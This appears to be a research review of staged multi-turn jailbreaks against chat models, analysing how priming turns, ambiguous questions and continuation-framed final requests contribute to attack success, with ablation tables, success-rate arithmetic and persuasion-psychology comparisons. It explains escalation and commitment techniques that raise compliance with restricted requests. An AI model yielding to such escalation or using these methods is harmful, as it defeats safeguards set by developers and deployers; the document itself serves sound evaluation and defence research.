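# Staged multi-turn jailbreaks of chat models: priming, ambiguity and the explicit request

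## The three stages and what it means for one to matter

A staged multi-turn jailbreak is an attempt to get a chat model to produce something it would refuse if asked directly. The user opens with harmless questions, gradually moves towards the restricted subject, and then asks for the restricted content as though it were the next step in the conversation. Researchers have published attacks of this kind since 2024, often with high success rates, but have been slower to establish which parts of the conversation make the model comply.

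Developers train chat models to answer most requests and refuse some. A company that builds a product on such a model can add its own rules in a system prompt, a set of instructions that usually comes before the user's text. In its glossary of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". This definition covers both trained refusals and a product's own rules.

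Before each reply, the model processes the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Two works from 2026 formalise this in nearly the same way: Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, and Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such attacks (the initials stand for "systematization of knowledge"). In symbols:

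rₜ ~ M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

Here M is the model, qₜ is the user's message at turn t, and rₜ is the reply. Hₜ₋₁ is the history, which consists of every earlier message and its reply, plus the system prompt if there is one. The sign ~ means that the reply is drawn at random from the replies the model might give, so the model may refuse a message on one occasion and answer it on another, even after the same history. The user writes only the q's, but the model's r's also enter the history and affect later replies. The model may therefore answer a message at turn eight that it would refuse at the start of a conversation.

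### The stages

Suppose a film club runs a bot that discusses the film of the month, and has told it in the system prompt not to reveal the ending. If a member asks outright how the film ends, the bot politely refuses.

A staged attempt begins with the priming stage, whose turns are harmless in themselves and set the subject and tone. Here, the member asks about the director, the setting and the cast. In the ambiguity stage, the turns approach the restricted subject in steps that each have an innocent reading. The member asks whether the mood darkens in the last act and which character changes most. Someone fishing for the ending might ask these questions, but so might someone deciding whether to bring a child. The member then makes the final request by asking the bot to continue its summary through the remaining scenes. This wording is an example of continuation framing, because it refers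 back to earlier text and never states the restricted thing in full. The member could also have asked for the ending openly.

The three-stage description grew out of work on gradual escalation. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) is an early and much-cited example. Li and colleagues describe a family of attacks in which harmless, ambiguous or loosely related turns make a later prohibited request look coherent and justified. They place 40 of the 45 methods they catalogue in this family, but it is broad. It includes methods that split a request into harmless-looking parts, and most of the 40 belong to a second family as well. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that the early turns can establish a harmless context, encourage a cooperative stance and introduce assumptions. By the time the request becomes more explicit, the model may have accepted part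 of the framing or written text that makes a refusal less likely. Both accounts propose a mechanism, but neither shows by itself that each stage contributes to an attack's success.

Researchers divide conversations into stages differently, since nothing in a conversation marks where one stage ends and the next begins. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) sort turns into early, middle and late. In *TRACE*, a study of a defence, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) grade the conversation at each user turn on five levels: benign, sensitive but benign, heading in a harmful direction, a disguised demand for harm, and an overt one. The two schemes can disagree, since a hurried attacker can reach the fourth level on the second turn.

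The defence that Miah and colleagues built also suggests a workable test for the ambiguity stage. At every turn, their model writes an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. The ambiguous turns would be those where both readings score fairly high. However, drift towards a sensitive subject is poor evidence of an attack. The team also built 600 innocent conversations, many of which move step by step towards a question that sounds alarming but deserves an answer, because a defence that learns only the pattern of an attack will refuse these users too.

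Many attacks do not pass through all three stages. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) trains a detector on data that include 4,986 conversations that escalate gradually and 903 in which a single hostile message appears late in an otherwise harmless exchange. Those 903 have something like a priming stage and a final request, but no middle stage. In another type of attack, the user skips priming and rephrases a refused request until the model complies. The three stages describe one common pattern, so findings about them may not hold for every multi-turn jailbreak.

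Staged attacks also differ from many-shot prompts, which put many worked examples into one message. A many-shot prompt may be as long as a conversation and may look like one, but its author wrote every line, and all the text is in q₁. In a staged attack, the text builds up in H, and the model writes about half of the turns. Li and colleagues draw a similar boundary. They require at least two user messages with real replies from the target, or several coordinated conversations, and they exclude single prompts that contain invented dialogues.

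### Necessary, sufficient, marginal

The claim that a stage "matters" can mean three things. The stage may be necessary, meaning the attack fails without it. It may be sufficient, meaning the attack succeeds with only that stage followed by a plain request. Or it may make a marginal contribution, raising the success rate when the other stages are in place. Invented figures for the film-club bot show how much these three can differ.

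| Conversation before the request for the ending | Endings revealed, out of 100 films |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Priming only | 15 |
| Ambiguous questions only | 40 |
| Priming, then ambiguous questions | 80 |

Priming is not necessary here, because the bot reveals 40 endings without it, and it is far from sufficient. Yet its marginal contribution is 40 points when the ambiguous questions follow, and only 5 when they do not. Given priming, the ambiguous questions add 65 points. The 40 and 65 points add up to 105, but the whole conversation gained only 70 over the direct request, so there is no correct way to divide the success between the stages. An experiment that removes one stage from a full attack measures that stage's marginal contribution in that attack, which is not enough to rank the stages in general.

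The final request needs separate treatment. Some message has to ask for the ending, or at least invite it, so this stage is trivially necessary. The useful comparison is between an explicit request and a prompt to continue, each following the same history.

Whether a stage is necessary also depends on what the model does without preparation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined an earlier evaluation built on 160 supposedly forbidden requests. Depending on the model, between 31 and 52 per cent of those requests had succeeded as written in a single attempt. Many of them did not violate any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. No stage can be necessary for goals like these, so a staged attack that "succeeds" on them shows very little about the stages.

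### Success rate, judge and budget

Nearly all of the evidence is reported as an attack success rate, the share of restricted goals for which a judge marks the model as having complied. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the rate counts goals, not attempts. If a tester gets the bot to reveal the endings of 20 out of 50 films, the rate is 40 per cent, whether each ending took one conversation or thirty.

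The judge is the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a success. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a language model scores each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a goal counts as met if any reply within the allowed turns scores 4 or more. Other judges give a yes or no. Some look at one reply and others at the whole history. This difference matters especially for staged attacks, because the chat model may decline the last question after it has already revealed most of what the attacker wanted.

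Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50 per cent, with a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each. The measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems. The same could happen when comparing two versions of one attack. If cutting the priming stage makes replies shorter or vaguer, and the judge is less accurate on such replies, its errors will account for part of the measured change.

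The budget is the number of turns, retries and restarts that a test allows the attacker. Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in K tries is then

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, 392 tries have a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues used 392 because one published attack had drawn that many replies per goal, while the method it claimed to beat had drawn one. They also sent the 160 plain requests, with no attack, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from 2023, set to give more random replies. At least one reply succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. This is a single-turn result on an old model, but the same arithmetic applies to multi-turn conversations.

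The average success rate per try does not determine the success rate over many tries. If a model always reveals one ending in five and never reveals the others, the rate after ten tries is still 20 per cent. If every ending has a 20 per cent chance on each try, the rate after ten tries is 89 per cent. A stage could therefore raise the rate reported over many tries merely by spreading the chances across more endings, without raising the average rate per try.

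### Three explanations

Li and colleagues set out two rival accounts of why multi-turn attacks work. The organisation hypothesis attributes success to how the turns are arranged, while the accumulation hypothesis attributes it to the length of the history, regardless of arrangement. The usual reports of attack success cannot separate the two, because more carefully arranged attacks also tend to run longer. A third account, the search explanation, comes from a finding by Zhang and colleagues that the success rate partly measures how much search the attacker could do, because with enough retries and restarts some attempts get through by chance.

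The three accounts predict different results if an experimenter changes the priming or ambiguity stage but keeps the number of attempts at the final request the same.

| Explanation | Remove the stage | Replace it with unrelated talk of equal length | Keep every turn but shuffle the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Success falls | Success falls | Success falls |
| Accumulation | Success falls | No change | No change |
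| Search | No change | No change | No change |

Experimenters therefore cannot distinguish the effect of organisation from that of accumulation just by removing a stage. They have to put something in its place, as Husieva and Alvarez do in one of their control conditions, where harmless filler turns precede the restricted request and match a real attack in depth and length. If the attacker may use the turns freed by removal for further tries, success should rise under the search explanation, and the extra tries can hide a real loss from the missing stage.

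Accumulation is the least clear-cut of the three, because added length can make refusals more or less likely. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents with padding added to their context and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably. One model that seldom refused without padding refused nearly 40 per cent of the time with 200,000 tokens of random text (a token is a word or part of a word). Such contexts are far longer than a ten-turn chat, but the result is evidence against any simple rule that longer histories weaken refusals.

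An apparent effect of length can also be an effect of dilution, in which unsafe text makes up a smaller share of the input. *LongGuard* (2026) separates the two for safety filters, which screen text for a chat model. When harmless filler lengthened the input from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe samples the filters caught fell from 76 to 25 per cent. When the unsafe text was repeated throughout the longer input instead, the filters did much better, and at the greatest length their detection rate was 42 points higher than with filler, so dilution accounted for most of the loss. Although these results are for filters, the same distinction matters when designing experiments on chat models, because filler turns both lengthen the history and dilute anything suspicious in it.

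More than one of the explanations can hold at once, and then the number of tries per goal affects how important a stage appears. Suppose a well-built ambiguity stage raises the chance of success on each try from 2 to 10 per cent. With one try per goal, the difference is 8 points. With ten independent tries, the success rates are 18 and 65 per cent, a difference of 47 points. With a hundred, they are 87 and almost 100 per cent, a difference of 13 points.

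## Experiments that remove or reword one stage

The simplest way to measure what a stage contributes is to remove it from an attack that works. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a small test of this kind on Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The article is about the gradual-escalation attack that Russinovich and Salem published with Eldan in 2024.

### A three-step attack on Llama 2

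The restricted goal was a mild one, a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first request was about swearing in general, and the second was about that word alone. The third was for new text using the word, and referred back to it without naming it. These steps correspond roughly to priming, ambiguity and a final request framed as a continuation. The second request was less innocuous than most ambiguous questions, since the model usually refused it when it came first.

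| Conversation | Request scored | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Middle request alone | Middle | 36.2% |
| Opening, middle | Middle | 99.99% |
| Middle, final as a follow-up | Final | 17.3% |
| Opening, middle, final as a follow-up | Final | 99.9% |
| Opening, middle, final stated explicitly | Final | under 1% |

In the original paper, Russinovich and colleagues specify that the 17.3 per cent applies when the final request follows a middle request that has already succeeded. Without the opening, the middle request succeeds 36.2 per cent of the time. Someone who skipped the opening and tried the other two steps once would therefore succeed in about 0.362 × 0.173, or 6 per cent, of attempts. Dropping the opening lowers the success rate by 83 percentage points if the count leaves out attempts that fail at the middle step, and by 94 points if it includes them.

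The 83-point difference is more informative about the mechanism because both histories contain a compliant middle reply, so a refusal left over from the middle step cannot explain it. But the opening may still have worked through that reply. After writing about swearing in general, a model may write a longer or franker passage about the one word, and that passage may make the final request succeed. An experimenter could test this by pasting the same middle reply into both histories.

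### Whether the final wording outweighs priming

Dropping the opening lowered the attack's success rate by 83 percentage points, while stating the final request explicitly lowered it by about 99. The wording of the final request may therefore matter more than priming. Percentage-point differences can mislead near 0 and 100, but the two effects rank the same way in odds. The full attack succeeds 999 times for each failure. Without the opening, there are about five failures for each success, and with the explicit wording, there are at least 99 failures for each success.

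But the explicit version differed from the original in two ways. It named the restricted thing, and its meaning no longer depended on the earlier text. An experimenter could vary these separately with the film-club bot. A member could ask the bot to continue its summary up to the scene that reveals the culprit, which names the restricted thing and refers back to the earlier text. Or the member could ask what to bear in mind during the last ten minutes, without referring to anything earlier, which does neither. Russinovich and Salem compared only the other two combinations, so either change, or both together, could have caused the drop.

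The middle request also named the swear word, and by their own figures it succeeded almost every time after the opening. Naming the word was therefore not enough to trigger a refusal. The model may have reacted to a message that both named the word and demanded new text.

A single rewording is also weak evidence for a claim about explicitness in general, because two sentences with the same meaning can get very different responses from a model. Profanity may also be a special case, because the restriction concerns one word and a model can learn to refuse messages that ask for it by name. Many other restricted goals have no such word. The test covered only one model and one task. It shows that the final wording can decide the outcome even after a full build-up, but not whether wording or priming generally matters more.

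### Removing one sentence from the history

Russinovich and Salem also took the model's last reply before the final request in a successful attack and added its sentences to the context one at a time. After each addition, they measured how likely the model's next reply was to begin with a word of agreement and how likely it was to begin with a typical word of refusal. The probability of agreement rose as the sentences accumulated, and the fourth sentence had the largest effect. When they left out the fourth sentence, the probability still climbed to 100 per cent. Removing other influential sentences in the same way gave similar results.

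They conclude that the context as a whole produces the jailbreak, and no single sentence is responsible. The result shows that no one sentence was necessary, but not that each sentence contributed a little. Suppose either of two sentences would be enough to make the model agree. Removing either one would change nothing, because the other would still be there. Both would therefore score zero in a removal test, although together they account for the whole effect.

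The test cannot separate the organisation hypothesis from the accumulation hypothesis, so the word "cumulative" should not be read as support for the latter. Both predict that the history would still work with one sentence missing, because the remaining sentences were all about the restricted subject and the model had written all of them in reply to the middle request. Separating the two would require using unrelated text as a replacement. The measure was also indirect, since a reply that opens with agreement can still turn into a refusal or an evasion.

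Removing whole turns has similar problems. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which mainly presents an attack, treats removal as only an approximate measure of a turn's contribution, because turns interact strongly.

### The full eight-cell design

To measure interactions between stages, an experimenter has to test every combination of them. Priming and ambiguity can each be present or absent. Every conversation needs a final request, so the third factor is whether that request is explicit or framed as a continuation. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or cells.

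This example again uses invented numbers for the film-club bot. It treats the four rates in the earlier film-club table as the rates for a request to continue, and adds four more for an explicit request. Every cell also includes a neutral summary of the first scene, so that the request to continue has something to refer to even when both earlier stages are missing.

| Conversation before the request (invented figures) | Endings revealed after an explicit request, % | Endings revealed after a request to continue, % |
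|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 5 | 10 |
| Priming only | 5 | 15 |
| Ambiguous questions only | 10 | 40 |
| Both stages | 15 | 80 |

The full attack gains 75 points over the plain explicit request. Removing one element alone from the full attack loses 40 points for priming, 65 for the ambiguous questions and 65 for continuation framing, a total of 170. Adding one element alone to the plain request gains 0, 5 and 5 points respectively, a total of 10. Both sets of measurements are correct, but neither divides the 75-point gain among the three elements.

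The difference comes from interactions. With a request to continue, the ambiguous questions raise the gain from priming from 5 points to 40, an interaction of 35 points. With an explicit request the corresponding gains are 0 and 5, and the interaction is only 5. The remaining 30 points appear only when all three elements are present. The whole gain then breaks down as follows:

- 10 points from single elements: 0 from priming, 5 from the ambiguous questions and 5 from continuation framing
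- 35 points from pairs: 5 from priming with ambiguous questions, 5 from priming with continuation framing, and 25 from ambiguous questions with continuation framing
- 30 points from all three together

The usual way to give each element a single figure is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that splits each interaction equally among the elements involved. Priming gets 0 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 10 = 15 points, the ambiguous questions get 5 + 2.5 + 12.5 + 10 = 30, and continuation framing also gets 30, for a total of 75. The equal split is a convention, however, and the more useful finding is that 65 of the 75 points depend on a combination of elements.

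Russinovich and Salem's table fills only three of the eight cells. The other two rates it reports are for the middle request, which is a different outcome. The missing cells include the explicit request with no history, which is needed to measure how much the whole attack raised the success rate, and the opening followed directly by the final request. The three cells are still enough to show that priming and wording interacted. If their effects had been additive, an explicit request after the middle step alone would have a success rate of about minus 82 per cent, which is impossible. At least one of the two changes must therefore lower the success rate less once the other has been made.

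A full design also needs a fair number of goals. With 100 different films in each cell, the 30-point three-way interaction in the invented example would have a standard error of about 10 points, so the data would be compatible with an interaction of roughly 10 to 50 points. Using the same films in every cell would probably narrow that range. The design keeps the turns in a fixed order, so it cannot replace experiments that shuffle them.

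### Seven models with and without history

Russinovich and Salem removed one step at a time, but Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, removed everything before the final message. They ran scripted five-turn conversations on seven models, using 1,000 scenarios about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content, and then sent each final message again on its own. The wording was the same both times, so the comparison isolates the effect of the history. Because the attacker couldn't adapt the script, the differences are unlikely to come from a search for prompts that work.

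| Model | Illegal activities: alone → with history, % | Change, points | Offensive content: alone → with history, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7 → 33.5 | +32.8 | 88.0 → 97.4 | +9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 → 59.4 | +32.0 | 73.8 → 66.0 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 → 43.9 | +15.0 | 78.8 → 84.6 | +5.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6 → 24.1 | +12.5 | 78.8 → 68.2 | −10.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8 → 14.4 | +2.6 | 71.2 → 80.8 | +9.6 |
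| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1 → 1.7 | +1.6 | 0.6 → 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 → 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 |

On illegal activities, including the conversation history made a large difference for four of the five OpenAI models but little difference for the other two companies' models. GPT-4o Mini refused nearly all the final messages when they were sent alone but answered a third of them when they followed the earlier turns. With history, Claude 3 Haiku's success count rose from 1 to 17, an increase of 1.6 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 13 to 2.

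Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute the contrast to differences between the companies' safety architectures. Their data support a difference between these models, but the evidence about model families is uneven because Anthropic and Google each had only one model in the test. The GPT models also varied widely. GPT-4o Mini gained 33 points on illegal activities, while GPT-5 Nano gained fewer than 3, a gain small enough to be chance. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

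The results for offensive content are harder to explain by priming alone. The five GPT models complied with 71 to 88 per cent of the final messages sent alone, which limited how much history could raise success. History lowered success for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini. These falls are 2.7 and 3.8 standard errors from zero if the scenarios are independent, so sampling error is an unlikely cause. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that the companies applied safety training unevenly across types of harm. Alternatively, the earlier turns may have made it more obvious that the subject was sensitive. Averaging over the two types of content can hide such effects. History lowered GPT-5 Mini's success rate by more than 10 points for offensive content and raised it by more than 10 points for the other type, so the average change is less than 1 point.

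In the Llama 2 experiment, an explicit final request succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time despite a full build-up. Kumarappan and Mujoo's test suggests that this result does not generalise to all explicit requests. Their final message was complete enough to send on its own, and history still raised its success rate by more than 30 points in two models. History can therefore have a large effect without continuation framing. The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiments differ in model, task and attack.

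The comparison removed the whole history at once, so it cannot separate the effect of priming from that of ambiguity. The researchers also did not replace the history with neutral conversation of equal length, so the gains could come from the arrangement of the turns or from the length of the history. Length alone does not explain the losses well, however, because the same models gained from five-turn histories on one type of content and lost on the other.

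Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence called "pretext stripping", in which the safety system evaluates the final message again without the conversation history. For GPT-4o Mini on illegal activities, this could remove most of the added risk. It would do little against a final request with continuation framing, because the message on its own contains nothing restricted. On offensive content, a system that relied only on the isolated message would also lose context that led two of the models to refuse more often.

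### A small request before a larger one

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler build-up, in which the user first asks for a milder version of the restricted content. In one part of the experiment, that content was harmless, as the user asked GPT-4o Mini to insult them. In the control condition, the user made this request first. In the "commitment" condition, the user had already asked for a milder insult and received it. Each condition had 1,000 conversations, and a language model judged whether the reply contained the insult. GPT-4o Mini complied in 18.8 per cent of conversations in the control condition and 100 per cent in the commitment condition.

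The smaller request is closer to the end of the ambiguity stage than to priming. Priming only sets a subject and tone, whereas the model's reply to the smaller request is already a weaker form of what the user wants. For this task and model, one such request was enough, with no priming and with the final request stated in full.

The control condition had no opening turn, so the commitment conversations differed from it in several ways. They were longer, and they included a cooperative reply from the model and an example of almost exactly the output that the user wanted next. In the same experiment, Meincke and colleagues also tested scarcity. In that test's control condition, the user first asked for help with an unspecified task, with unlimited time, and the model agreed. The user then made the usual request for the insult, which succeeded 13.2 per cent of the time. An extra turn and a general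 promise of help therefore did not raise compliance above the 18.8 per cent for the bare request, so the relevant factor was probably the content of the earlier exchange. However, the experiment was not designed for this comparison, and the mention of unlimited time may have had its own effect.

The same test shows how sensitive the model was to wording. When the opening mentioned a 60-second limit instead of unlimited time, compliance rose from 13.2 to 85.1 per cent. Changing one detail of a harmless first message thus changed compliance nearly as much as a prior insult did. Meincke and colleagues advise against using their results to rank the persuasion techniques, since each figure depends on how they worded that technique.

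Later models have been more resistant, but the effect persists. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the persuasion techniques combined raised compliance from 23 to 33 per cent, after the team had excluded 22 of 49 comparisons in which compliance was stuck at the top or bottom of the scale. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on restricted technical requests, with reasoning switched on. Making a smaller request first raised compliance from 47 to 83 per cent over 18,000 conversations. The team had chosen requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so compliance had room to change. The 36-point gain is good evidence that a related earlier request still raises compliance in newer models, but it does not show how much compliance would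 rise for requests that models consistently refuse.

### The foot-in-the-door effect: explanation or analogy

Both research groups compare their results with the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Freedman and Fraser demonstrated the effect in the 1960s. The usual experiment has the same structure as the Wharton test, with a control group that receives only the larger request.

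The effect is modest and unreliable in people. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, about 59 per cent would have agreed after the small request and 41 per cent without it. The correlation in the Wharton insult task was about 0.83. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication of the original experiment. In the replication, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

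The conditions differ as well as the size. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied who made the second request and when. The technique worked if a different person asked or if two days passed. If the same person asked again at once, participants were less likely to agree than those who had received only the large request. In a chat, the same user asks again at once, so this experiment suggests the technique would fail there. The 1984 meta-analysis also found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, such as a charitable cause, which a jailbreak usually lacks.

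Another mismatch involves the reverse technique, door-in-the-face, which starts with a large request that the other person is expected to refuse and then retreats to a smaller one. The two techniques are about equally effective in people, with average correlations of 0.17 and 0.15, but their effectiveness differs widely in language models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews published escalation attacks with average success rates of 84 to 94 per cent, and work that ranks retreat-based strategies among the weakest.

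An explanation would have to identify the process that produces the effect in people and show that it also operates in models. Psychologists do not agree on a single process. One long-standing candidate is self-perception, in which people who have agreed once come to see themselves as the sort of person who agrees. The 1984 meta-analysis did not find the relationship with effort that this theory predicts, and concluded that the theory was seriously flawed. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that six processes can be at work, including self-perception, a desire for consistency and resistance to pressure, and that their combined effect may raise compliance, lower it or leave it unchanged. This may well be right about people, but it is too flexible to be of much use as an explanation of jailbreaks unless someone can show which of the six processes has a counterpart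 in a model.

A simpler explanation is that language models learn to continue text. If the history contains a request and a cooperative reply, another cooperative reply is a likely continuation. Russinovich and Salem found evidence of this tendency in a setting without any requests. They gave Llama 2 a short text about two men, added increasingly angry sentences, and found that the model became much more likely to complete the next line with a swear word. The model hadn't agreed to anything, so commitment cannot explain the change.

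The continuation account may also explain why door-in-the-face works badly on models, since its first step puts a refusal into the history. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* cites a multilingual study in which attack success fell from 54.7 to 6.6 per cent when the model's first reply was a refusal.

This comparison is only observational, and a model is more likely to refuse at the outset if it would refuse the goal anyway. The same paper cites an experiment in which inserting invented refusals into the context reduced attack success. This is stronger evidence that the earlier text itself has an effect.

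Meincke and colleagues tentatively suggest that models learn from human writing, in which people often follow through on what they have agreed to, and that further training then rewards polite and cooperative replies. The human effect would then be one cause of the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but it does not explain why models would pick up the tendency to agree again without the conditions that limit it in people.

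An experiment could separate commitment from continuation by attributing the first cooperative reply in the history to a different assistant. The effect should be much weaker if it depends on commitment, but should mostly remain if it depends on continuation. Many-shot prompts already provide some evidence for continuation, since they raise the chance of a harmful reply even though the model never agreed to anything.

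## Experiments that change the order and pace of the questions

Removing a stage also shortens the conversation. Li and colleagues avoided this in three experiments by keeping the number of turns roughly fixed and changing their content. The first compared gradual escalation with repetition of the same request. The second varied the order of the preparatory questions, and the third varied how fast they escalated.

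### Repeating a request or building up to it

The first experiment used four models and 100 restricted goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set. In the direct condition, the attacker made the request with no earlier messages. In the repeated condition, the attacker made the request again after each refusal, slightly reworded, up to ten times. In the escalating condition, the attacker started with safe, related topics and moved gradually towards the request over at most ten turns.

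| Model | Direct request, % | Repeated request, % | Gradual escalation, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repetition added only 2 to 6 points to the success of a direct request, while escalation outperformed repetition by 35 to 59 points. Li and colleagues cautiously conclude that the arrangement of the turns probably contributes something beyond the amount of context.

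The scoring is unlikely to have produced a gap this large. GPT-4o judged every reply under the same instructions. An attempt counted as a success if any reply within the budget succeeded, which should favour repetition because it gave the model up to ten chances to answer the full request. GPT-4o was also one of the four targets, so it graded its own replies, but the gap is about as large for the other three models.

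The repeated condition is a poor control for length, however, because its history fills up with refusals. The escalating conversations came from the attack in *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which depended more on its later questions than on its early ones in the paper's own tests. That attack keeps refused questions out of the history, so the two histories differed in the model's replies as well as in the user's questions. They probably differed in length too, since a refusal often takes a few sentences and a cooperative answer can take a page.

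Jailbreaks succeed much less often in conversations that already contain a refusal. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) covered six models and seven languages. After an initial refusal, which occurred in 29 per cent of conversations, no combination of model and language had a success rate above 19 per cent. The overall figures imply a success rate of about 74 per cent for the other conversations. The comparison is observational, so the refusals themselves may account for only part of the difference.

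*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports an experiment on nine commercial models, tested in August 2026. The 60 target questions asked for a negative opinion about a class of real institutions, which models often decline to give. In one condition, the model first refused an extreme request on a different topic. This earlier refusal lowered compliance with the target question by 12 to 31 points on five models, but raised it by 17 points on Claude Opus 5 and 11 on Opus 4.5. The repeated condition may therefore be a fairer comparison for some models than for others. For many models, part of the gap between repetition and escalation probably exists because earlier refusals lower compliance, not because a gradual approach raises it.

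Deleting the refusals would not make repetition a better control for length, because each repetition would then be a fresh attempt at the direct request. It would make a good control for the search explanation, though. GPT-4o complied with 12 per cent of direct requests. If every goal had that chance on each of ten fresh attempts, the share that succeeded at least once would be

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72 per cent,

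which is almost the same as the 71 per cent for escalation. The corresponding figure for Llama-3.3-70B is 40 per cent, against 44 for escalation. These calculations give upper limits, because some goals are much harder than others, and the true figures could be far lower. But the experiment did not include this condition, so it cannot show how much of the gap ten fresh attempts would have closed.

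### When a persistent user succeeds

Persistence can be much more effective than it was in that experiment. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful goals, one medical and the other about weapons. A safety classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

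For the shorter conversations, the researchers generated two alternatives for every message after the first, which gave 2,048 complete conversations in each of ten runs per model and goal. For the longer ones, they followed 2,500 single conversations per model and goal.

| Model's reply | Safe replies across the models and goals, % |
|---|---|
| First | 85–100 |
| Sixth | 38–61 |
| Fifty-first | 15–44 |

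These percentages are not directly comparable with the success rates of Li and colleagues. They are percentages of replies on two goals, whereas an attack success rate is a percentage of goals. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so the model could build on compliant answers earlier in the history. The simulated user could also do more than reword a request. In a long conversation that Salmani and Lewis break down by speaker, the classifier labelled a growing share of the user's messages safe, while the model's replies became less safe. They point out that such messages may pursue the goal through indirect wording or innocent-looking follow-ups. If so, a conversation that began as persistence came to resemble the ambiguity stage.

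The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first six replies, and by only another 16 to 23 over the next 45. If every additional turn weakened the model equally, most of the decline would have come later. A version of the accumulation hypothesis in which the first few turns matter most would still fit these results. Salmani and Lewis say that their experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all changed together.

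### Rising, mild and shuffled questions

The second experiment by Li and colleagues is a better test of organisation because it fixed the number of turns and varied the preparatory questions. These came from a dataset that grades each question by how malicious it is. The researchers combined them with 50 restricted requests from AdvBench, another public test set. The grades rose throughout the conversation in one condition, stayed low in another, and were shuffled in the third.

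| Model | Rising, % | All mild, % | Shuffled, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna-13B | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama-3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |
| Average | 89 | 77 | 60 |

Conversations with only mild questions had an average success rate of 77 per cent, against 89 per cent when the questions escalated. Easy goals do not fully explain this, because the gains Li and colleagues report imply that success started at or near zero on ChatGLM, Qwen2, Llama-3 and Gemma. The all-mild conversations raised success on these four models by 46 to 96 percentage points, so many goals did not require steady escalation.

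That does not show that priming is sufficient, because a mild question in this dataset is one with a low grade for malice, and it may still hint at a restricted subject. The all-mild condition could therefore include some of the ambiguity stage. In the film-club example, a question about the mood of the last act might count as mild, although it moves the conversation towards the ending. To isolate priming, the experimenter would need questions that a separate group of raters considered harmless even when they knew the final request.

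Rising order made a large difference on two models, taking Llama-3 from 46 per cent with mild questions to 82 per cent, and Gemma from 48 to 72. Li and colleagues describe it as the strongest arrangement on every model, but on three of the seven it only tied with the best alternative. It tied with the mild questions on the two Vicuna models and with the shuffled order on Mistral. All three ties were at 96 or 100 per cent, which left little or no room for improvement.

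On Qwen2, Gemma and ChatGLM, rising order beat the best alternative by 4, 6 and 8 points. With 50 goals, those leads are two, three and four goals, and each could easily be due to chance. Rising order clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama-3. Its 34-point lead over the shuffled order there is nearly four standard errors, if the goals are treated as independent.

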